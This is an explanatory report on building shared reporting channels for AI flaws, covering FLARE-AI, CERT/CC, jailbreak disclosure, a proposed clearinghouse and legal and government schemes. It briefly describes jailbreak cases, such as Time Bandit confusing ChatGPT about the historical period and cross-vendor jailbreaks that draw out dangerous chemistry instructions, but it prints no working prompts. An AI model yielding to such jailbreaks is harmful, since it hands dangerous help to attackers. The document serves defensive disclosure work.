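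## Attempts to build a shared reporting channel for AI flaws

If someone reports a jailbreak to Anthropic and the same technique works on Google's models, Google will learn of it only if the finder or Anthropic passes it on. On 1 July 2026, a group of researchers launched FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website where anyone can write a single report and send it to several organisations. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *FLARE-AI*, a paper for ICML, the conference that also published the model-stealing attack.

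### From safe harbour to a reporting website

The group spent about two years working toward the website, according to its launch post, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The first step was *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which called on AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can stop a study by closing an account, without going to court. Members of the group then helped develop Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the plan that hackers tried out on OLMo at DEF CON in 2024.

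A workshop that year led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which recommended three practices from software security: researchers should submit structured flaw reports, and developers should offer safe harbour and run programmes to receive the reports. Stanford CRFM's summary of the proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), also calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected.

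FLARE-AI supplies the structured report and a way to send it, but it is not a coordination centre because it has no staff to confirm flaws, negotiate embargoes or follow up with companies that do not answer. Myers said in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the group had been discussing a pilot of such a centre with possible partners. For now, coordination falls to the organisations that receive the reports, especially CERT/CC.

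CERT/CC belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose staff published lessons from coordinating machine-learning flaws in 2024. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, advised the FLARE-AI team. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she points out that someone who spots a problem in one model is not checking whether other companies' products share it. A coordinator can check those products.

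### Twelve existing ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing their own form. These included the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, as well as several public databases of AI incidents. MITRE's form for attacks on AI had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

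Many forms also did not ask for details that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. A flaw may appear in only one of these, yet most forms asked for little about the system beyond the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public, which affects how urgently a company must act.

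Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, but recipients wanted more detail. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found. They disliked unclear terms and wanted an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer, such as which model a product used.

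These sessions tested only whether people could complete the form. The paper leaves the form's effect on the number of reports and the speed of repairs to future research.

### What a report contains

The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is "yes", the website stops the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime.

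A reporter must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The required fields cover basics such as the affected system, the kind of flaw and its effects. In the optional fields, a reporter can give contact details and steps to reproduce the flaw, attach evidence and explain any plans to publish.

People who report a flaw rate its severity separately for individuals and for society. Academics had pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a lot to society.

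The paper includes a sample report of the 2024 model-stealing attack, written as if by the attack's finder. It rates the attack's severity as high and states that the attack has already caused harm. But Carlini and colleagues, who carried out the real attack with OpenAI's permission, saw no practical consequence of knowing a model's last layer. Although the sample is only an illustration, a real finder could easily overstate a flaw in the same way, and the developer would have to reassess it.

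### How a report reaches developers and CERT/CC

FLARE-AI turns a reporter's answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. When the reporter names a model, the website suggests sending the report to the model's developer, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it privately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

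Most of this delivery system was not working at launch. Zhu and colleagues called the website a demo and sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, the website produced a list and a file to download. Neither the paper nor the launch post gives the number of reports received or names a flaw that a company fixed as a result. Because FLARE-AI does not store reports, evidence of its use would have to come mainly from the recipients.

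CERT/CC receives reports through VINCE, its platform for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and the Software Engineering Institute's AI security team review each report. If they think it warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the businesses that build on those developers' models. They can also issue a CVE number and publish a public advisory called a vulnerability note.

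Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence during the 2023 DEF CON event, warned in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such a service has to manage a large number of reports, many of them minor, and needs the backing of organisations that people trust. CERT/CC's involvement helps provide that backing. Managing the reports may get harder, because the form saves time for careless finders as well as careful ones, and a single poor report can now occupy staff at a dozen organisations.

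Security researchers who tried the form expected many reports of jailbreaks that differed only slightly in wording. They suggested software that would find duplicates by comparing the meaning of reports. Staff would still need to decide whether two prompts exploit the same weakness, since one classifier update might block both or only one.

### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets dangerous chemistry instructions from models made by companies A, B and C. She knows of no harm so far, but someone could misuse the prompt, so the website classifies her submission as a vulnerability report. She lists the three models and how she accessed them, gives the number of attempts and successes, and says she plans to publish in 90 days. She includes the prompt in the steps to reproduce the flaw.

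She then has to decide who should get the report. A public incident database does not need a working prompt. Longpre and colleagues describe controls that would give developers the full details and databases only the public information. Until those controls work reliably, she would be safer sending the prompt only to the three companies and CERT/CC.

If each recipient had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the prompt during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent with four recipients (1 − 0.98^4) and 22 per cent with 12. The 2 per cent is hypothetical, but the risk grows with the number of recipients whatever the true figure is.

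Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. Their website reduces this risk by not keeping reports, but recipients still have to protect their copies, perhaps long after a company has blocked the original wording.

Suppose company A trains a classifier on the prompt within two weeks, company B replies that jailbreaks are outside its programme's scope, and company C sends only an automated acknowledgement. Neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can order B or C to act. But CERT/CC can make sure all three have the same information, and a company may find CERT/CC harder to ignore than an unknown researcher.

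After 90 days, the models from B and C may still give the dangerous answers. The researcher could announce that the jailbreak exists, how often it worked and which company had blocked it, but keep the prompt secret. That would pressure B and C without giving attackers a working prompt, although a skilled attacker might learn something from even a brief description.

### CERT/CC's published jailbreak cases

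CERT/CC had published cases of this kind before FLARE-AI existed. In January 2025, its note VU#733789 described Time Bandit, a jailbreak that bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards by confusing the model about the historical period it was in. In April, VU#667211 covered two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This second case closely resembles the example of companies A, B and C. A shared channel for reporting jailbreaks therefore already existed, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

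Getting a CVE number for a jailbreak may be harder than getting a vulnerability note, because a vendor can refuse to issue the number, as OpenAI does. A finder who disagreed could appeal to MITRE, which has authority over such disputes. CERT/CC can publish a note under its own name, so it can warn the public even if the vendor does not consider the jailbreak a vulnerability.

Longpre and colleagues write that the CVE register contained only two flaws related to machine learning. That count must be out of date or very narrow, because EchoLeak and the Gemini CLI flaw both have CVE numbers. It is more plausible if it covers only attacks on models themselves, not flaws in the products around them.

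### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse with much more responsibility. The clearinghouse would accept jailbreak reports year-round from users and outside researchers after verifying their identities. Its staff would grade each report on a common scale, with help from specialists who could judge, for instance, whether a chemical recipe would work.

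The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty from the participating companies. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

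This would fill several gaps in FLARE-AI for the researcher with the three-company jailbreak. She would have someone to confirm her finding and agree on an embargo, and she could be paid without joining each company's confidential bounty. Company C could still ignore the report, but the published figures would show an unfixed jailbreak, which companies that advertise their models' safety would have a reason to avoid.

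The common scale would also help with disputes over severity. At present, a company can pay a bounty for a jailbreak that another company considers trivial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale as a start and want similar scales for other dangers. Under their proposal, companies would still grade reports themselves, but finders could appeal to an independent expert. A senior manager would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include such decisions in its published statistics.

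Under the proposal, the companies would help write the grading scale and pay the bounties, so they could threaten to leave if the grades embarrassed them. The shared collections of jailbreaks would also be much more valuable to a thief than anything FLARE-AI holds, because a single theft could expose jailbreaks for many companies' models, and some might still work. Keeping full prompts in a restricted archive and sending each developer only those that affect its models would limit the damage, but would make the collections less useful for training classifiers against new attacks.

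The number of jailbreaks could also be a problem. One of the two authors worked on a study that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. If each combination became a separate case, the clearinghouse would soon have the same backlog as open-source maintainers. It would have to group jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit and choose a few examples from each group for developers to test.

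Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not set a length for the embargo. Ninety days would be generous for a developer that only needs to retrain a classifier but too short for one that has to retrain a model. A fixed date is easier to defend if publication leaves out the prompt. The narrower NDA they propose would allow this.

Anthropic already accepts part of this approach for computer-security jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who report a jailbreak through its unpaid channel may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Researchers who find a biological jailbreak have no equivalent.

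### Private sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement already lets member companies exchange jailbreaks and advice on defences. They don't have to send working prompts to a wider group, so leaks are less likely. A developer may also share more with a few companies that have signed the same agreement than with a public body.

Under this arrangement, a finder outside the member companies has to report a flaw to one of them and hope that it tells the others. The finder gets no independent grade for the flaw, no publication date and no promise of credit. A developer outside the forum may not be told about the flaw even if its own model has it. Outsiders cannot tell how often the members exchange jailbreaks.

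A clearinghouse could work alongside the forum, taking reports from outsiders and warning developers that are not forum members, while the forum's members exchanged the technical details of their defences.

Another industry group, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, has proposed a confidential channel for AI security incidents in a draft described in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Organisations would report attacks involving AI agents, misbehaving agents, and near misses. The channel could reveal problems that no outside researcher would see, but it would also add another place to report unless it can exchange reports with FLARE-AI and CERT/CC.

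### Legal protection for finders

A finder who reports a flaw to several companies also gives each one written evidence of testing that may have broken its terms of use. The FLARE-AI team changed the label "policy violations" on its form to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make finders admit wrongdoing. The new label gives no legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues accept that finders still need safe harbour.

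The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research, meaning testing to find or fix a security flaw. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also protects someone studying a flaw like EchoLeak better than someone studying a model's racist answers, which may not count as a security flaw.

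American copyright law forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office's exemptions allow some security research, but in 2024 the government declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The government reasoned in part that researchers' main obstacles, such as account closures, came from the companies' control of their own services. A safe-harbour promise from the companies could remove those obstacles, whereas an exemption would not have.

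Even if researchers are safe from prosecution for computer crime, other laws can stop them from publishing. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on an iPhone exploit because of trade secrets, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### What government reporting schemes cover

Governments are also setting up reporting schemes, but most cover software flaws rather than a model's output. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a clearinghouse named Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle is meant to collect and check software flaws that people find with AI, remove duplicates and speed up repairs. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would instead handle flaws in AI systems themselves.

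| Scheme | What it covers | Would it cover a jailbreak that gives weapons advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (US) | Software flaws discovered with AI | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Security of software and connected devices | Generally no |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Only after serious harm, and only for those systems |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (US bill) | AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws | Probably, but reporting would be voluntary |

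Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, the platform through which CERT/CC also receives FLARE-AI's reports. Jailbreak reports may therefore have to compete for attention with a very large number of ordinary software bugs.

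Companies that share information also want legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share information about cyber threats. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Even with the act in force, lawyers could argue over whether a prompt that produces biological instructions counts as a cyber threat.

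The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. Since September 2026, they must also give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. This could apply to a prompt injection that steals files through an AI application, but normally not to a chatbot that gives a user dangerous advice, because the product's own security may be intact.

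The American bill comes closest to covering the flaws that FLARE-AI accepts. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would develop common definitions, reporting standards and a national database. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Ross's office, presents the bill mainly as a way for developers to disclose flaws in their own models.

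Avijit Ghosh and the other leaders of FLARE-AI told Knight that such a database would encourage developers to fix flaws and help people compare systems. Its value would depend on how many developers took part. A company that reported every jailbreak could look less safe than one that reported none, unless people outside the companies could add their own reports.
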